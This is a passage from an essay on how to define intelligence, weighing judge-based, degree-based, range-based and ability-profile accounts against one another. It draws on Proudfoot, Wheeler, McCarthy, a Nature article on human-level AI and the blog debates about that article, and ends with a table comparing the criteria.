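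A model that failed the test could still be intelligent, because Proudfoot says only that passing is sufficient for intelligence. For the same reason, her criterion can't show that a route planner isn't intelligent. It could support people's judgement that language models are intelligent, but not their judgement that ordinary programs aren't.

### What if the judges disagree?

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing thought intelligence was response-dependent, but gives the judge a smaller role. He contrasts red with water. There may be nothing more to being red than looking red to the right people in the right light. People first identified water by how it looked, felt and tasted, but being H₂O is what makes something water. A liquid that seemed like water but had a different chemical make-up would not be water, just as fool's gold is not gold.

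Wheeler thinks intelligence, like water, is defined by its underlying structure. A judge who calls a machine intelligent is provisionally assuming that it has the right kind of processing inside. If engineers then opened the machine and found a table of stored replies, people could withdraw the judgement.

According to Wheeler, Proudfoot in effect treats intelligence like the colour red, which causes two problems. First, an AI expert might refuse to call a program intelligent because they understand it well. If the expert is wrong, Proudfoot's account can explain the mistake only by saying that the average judge disagrees, which seems a poor reason. Second, her account risks being circular. People can see red without using the concept of red, but judging whether something is intelligent takes intelligence, so the account relies on what it is meant to explain.

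Defining intelligence by people's judgement, as one might define "red", causes more trouble when those judgements change. If judges learned to spot today's language models, a model that had met the criterion would stop meeting it, even though its weights were the same. The definition could avoid this by specifying judges from a particular time. Tomatoes would still be red if everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, because "red" depends on normal sight as it is now. But there is no obvious date to choose for intelligence, since the people who tried ELIZA in the 1960s had never used a chatbot before, while judges in 2026 have used them for years.

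People's judgements also differ at any one time. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, most students called current systems intelligent, but most senior researchers did not. If intelligence is like water, one group is mistaken, and facts about the machines could settle which. But nobody knows what those facts are. Wheeler expects them to concern a pattern of computation that brains and computers could share, but there may be no single pattern. Jade turned out to be two different minerals that look alike, and intelligence could turn out to be several kinds of processing that produce similar behaviour.

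### A little intelligence in ordinary programs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, argued in his 1979 paper *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that even a thermostat has beliefs. In his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or about right, and it turns the heating on or off to match, but it has no beliefs about other things, such as the weather. McCarthy thought it legitimate to credit a machine with a belief if this gave the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helped people to predict, repair or improve the machine. He considered it legitimate but unnecessary for a thermostat, since anyone can understand a thermostat without it.

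McCarthy defined intelligence in a similarly inclusive way, though having beliefs isn't the same as being intelligent. He called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and wrote that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The philosopher Peter Millican, whom Proudfoot quotes, would reserve the word for "sophisticated information processing for some purpose". He admits that this would revise the ordinary, human-centred idea. A route planner easily meets McCarthy's definition and probably Millican's.

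If intelligence comes in degrees, language models and ordinary programs may both have some, even though people call only language models intelligent. Everyone has some height, but people call only some of them tall. Someone who says that a route planner isn't intelligent may likewise mean that it has too little intelligence to be called intelligent. This fits the ratings that Ladak and colleagues collected, in which people rated a Roomba as having more agency than a hard drive but less than ChatGPT.

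However, this doesn't explain why people put language models higher on the scale. Height is easy to compare because it is a single measurement. Deep Blue was better than a rat at chess, and the rat was better at everything else, so ranking them requires deciding how much each ability counts. The inclusive definitions don't settle this. If intelligence were judged by performance at the system's own task, the route planner would score close to the maximum and people's ranking would be wrong. If it is judged by the range of tasks a system can do, the ranking makes sense, but then the difference in range explains the ranking, and saying that intelligence comes in degrees adds little.

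An inclusive definition can also be too weak to be useful. If a thermostat is slightly intelligent, so is a toilet cistern, which stops filling when the water reaches the right level. Millican's word "sophisticated" would probably exclude both, but it leaves open how sophisticated a program has to be.

### Range as the mark of intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their argument. They start from the common idea that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They don't think there is a sharp threshold, but they think people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, despite being superhuman at arithmetic. Chess programs and route planners would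 fail for the same reason.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues infer intelligence from what a system does, as people do with each other. Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes their three levels of evidence. A system reaches the first by reading, writing and holding a conversation, and the second by winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. The researchers thought the best language models had reached the first two levels. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture later that year is at least a step towards the third.

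They also reject several extra requirements. A system needn't act on its own initiative, since people would call an oracle intelligent even if it only answered questions. It doesn't need a body, because people would attribute intelligence to an alien they knew only by radio. And it doesn't have to learn quickly, since someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who takes one. This last argument is weak because, although the two masters are equally good at chess, most people would bet on the faster learner if both had to learn an unfamiliar game. Chollet's definition is meant to capture this difference.

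Some philosophers who commented on Daily Nous weren't convinced. Daniel Story objected that the article defines general intelligence by what people can do, but then dismisses the requirement of a body as biased towards people. Will Conner pointed out that even if the alien on the radio is intelligent, this doesn't show that it has *general* intelligence, which is what the article set out to establish. The same distinction applies to chess programs, which might have a narrow kind of intelligence even if general intelligence requires range.

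Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. He pointed out that a large enough lookup table would behave just as well. He also compared the problem to shopping for apples. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Likewise, he thinks it reasonable to ask for more evidence of intelligence from a machine than from a person.

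This is a fair point about evidence, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo made a similar one about giving IQ tests to machines. But Maudlin went further and said that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. That follows only if language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

One reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objected that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so an intelligent system must work out for itself what is worth doing. If it can't, the reader argued, the general intelligence belongs to its user. Another reader replied that language models already set smaller goals on the way to larger ones, and that companies may simply prefer predictable products. A translator who only accepts the work her clients send is no less intelligent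 for that, although she could choose her own projects. The ability to choose goals seems to matter more for independence than for intelligence.

Brian Leiter, the philosopher who runs the blog, gave an example from law. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. Language models learn from the written opinions, so they decide cases more like law students than like judges. But as another reader suggested, this could show ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. A brilliant law student who had read only the official opinions would make the same mistake.

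In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and two colleagues argue that the *Nature* article confuses high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Both sides agree that flexibility is what matters, so the dispute is about the evidence. The objection works well against exam results, but less well against results on open mathematical problems or games with unknown rules.

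### Can the sceptics say what would change their minds?

Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London who studies insects, thinks some sceptics have made their view impossible to refute. In *The Mimicry Trap*, a 2026 paper in the PhilSci Archive, he describes people who admit that a performance is impressive but call it mere imitation because of who or what produced it.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry as a teenager. In 1772 printers refused to publish her poems because they didn't believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she was the author. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because he had decided beforehand what an African could do. Gilestro stresses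 that he is comparing the form of the arguments, and that he is not comparing the wrongs done to enslaved people with anything that happens to software.

Gilestro's main modern example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls AI "agency without intelligence". Gilestro reconstructs Floridi's argument in two steps. The first is that intelligence requires a system to process meanings, and the second is that language models process only the form of a text. It follows that language models are not intelligent, however well they perform. The first step is acceptable as a definition, since definitions aren't predictions. The second sounds like a factual claim about language models, but it comes with no test that could show it to be false.

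Gilestro asks sceptics to name a test that would change their minds. It must be possible to run in principle, it must count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and the sceptic must choose it before seeing the results. He doesn't object to people who doubt that language models have goals of their own, or that their words connect to the world, as long as they say what evidence would matter.

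People who deny that a route planner is intelligent can easily meet these conditions. They could agree to reconsider if the planner handled a task nobody had prepared it for, such as finding a hotel for a passenger who was afraid of heights. They would accept this as a sign of intelligence in a person, and the planner could not do it. A blanket denial that language models are intelligent is harder to defend, because the models pass many of the obvious tests. Maudlin's view might survive, since he wants a system to work in a way suitably similar to people. Nobody can test for that yet because, as he admits, nobody understands how people do it.

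The same conditions also help to test overconfident claims that AI is intelligent. Meyer, in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, argues that language models show so many signs of intelligence that sceptics now have the burden of proof. He says that denying AI's intelligence because it works differently from a brain is like saying that aeroplanes can't fly because they don't flap their wings. The comparison answers that objection well, but shifting the burden of proof doesn't settle much. In 1950, Berkeley's readers could have issued the same challenge about a calculating machine. The believer also has to say which failures would count as evidence against the machine's intelligence.

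### Should people stop using the word?

Others think the word itself is the problem. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, in *The limits of machine intelligence*, call the concept "both nebulous and potentially dangerous", noting that eugenicists in the twentieth century used early intelligence tests to oppress minorities and the poor. A vague word with that history is a poor basis for comparing people, let alone for comparing people with machines.

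The usual way of comparing AI systems with people also assumes a single scale, with narrow AI at the bottom, people above it and superintelligence at the top. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that this scale puts narrow programs below people even when they do their one task better than any person. It would also put bats below people, although bats are better at using sonar. One could instead list each system's abilities separately, as the exam by Hendrycks and colleagues would do if it left out the total. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term storage are more informative than its total.

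The forum post *The Futility of Intelligence* suggests deleting the word "intelligence" from a sentence to see whether anything is lost. Nothing is lost from "The program won because of its intelligence", because the word doesn't explain how the program won. If people described chess engines and language models only by their abilities, they wouldn't need to decide which deserved to be called intelligent. The engine would have a very high score for chess and zeros for everything else, while the language model would have a mixture of high and middling scores.

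But some sentences lose meaning when a list of tested abilities replaces the word "intelligent". If a manager calls a new employee intelligent, colleagues expect her to cope with problems that aren't in her job description. They couldn't infer this from a list of tested abilities unless those abilities tend to go together, as they do in people and, to a large extent, in language models. If Anyone Builds It's *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* makes a similar point about humans. Separate instincts for each task can't explain how people learned to fly and explore the deep ocean, because their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

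Adding "coping with unfamiliar tasks" to the list of abilities would make the list much more useful, but that phrase is a longer name for most of what people mean by intelligence. A profile of abilities is therefore better as an addition to the word "intelligence" than as a replacement for it. It is most useful for systems with very uneven abilities, because a single score leaves out the most information about them.

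### What a good definition has to do

A definition should cover people and animals as well as machines, since people used the word long before there were computers. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) argues that a language model's fluency isn't enough to make it intelligent. A definition should also allow degrees, because crows seem more intelligent than ants and less intelligent than people. Researchers need to be able to test whether something meets the definition, and a table of stored answers shouldn't meet it.

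People shouldn't change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. In February 1996 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he had once believed chess required thought, but now realised it didn't. Chess may have been a poor test, but if people treat every success as proof that the task never needed intelligence, no machine can ever qualify as intelligent.

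| Requirement | Judges help to decide (Proudfoot) | Degrees in all programs (McCarthy) | Range and new tasks | Separate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers people and animals | No, the criterion is for computers | Yes | Yes, if the tasks aren't all human ones | Yes |
| Allows degrees | No, a machine either passes or doesn't | Yes | Yes, if there is no single pass mark | Yes, for each ability |
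| Testable | Yes | Only with an agreed measure | Yes | Yes |
| Excludes a table of answers | Only because nobody could build one | No | Yes, if the tasks must be new | Only if the test items are new |
| Stays the same when machines succeed | No, judges learn and change their minds | Yes | Yes, if people fix the requirement first | Yes |

Range is the best criterion, but only if the version in *Nature* is changed. Chen, Belkin and colleagues define general intelligence by human tasks, so a crow would do badly however cleverly it used tools. It would be fairer to ask how many kinds of unfamiliar task a system can handle, given its body and senses. In an experiment Gilestro describes, bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target by watching another bee. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of copying the other bee's choice of a more distant one. Under the fairer test, the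 bumblebees would get some credit for this, though far less than a person.

Requiring new tasks also rules out Block's machine more neatly than Proudfoot's restriction to the actual world does. The machine's programmers had to prepare a reply to everything a judge could type, so no conversation could be new to it. It would not count as flexible even in an imaginary universe large enough to hold it.
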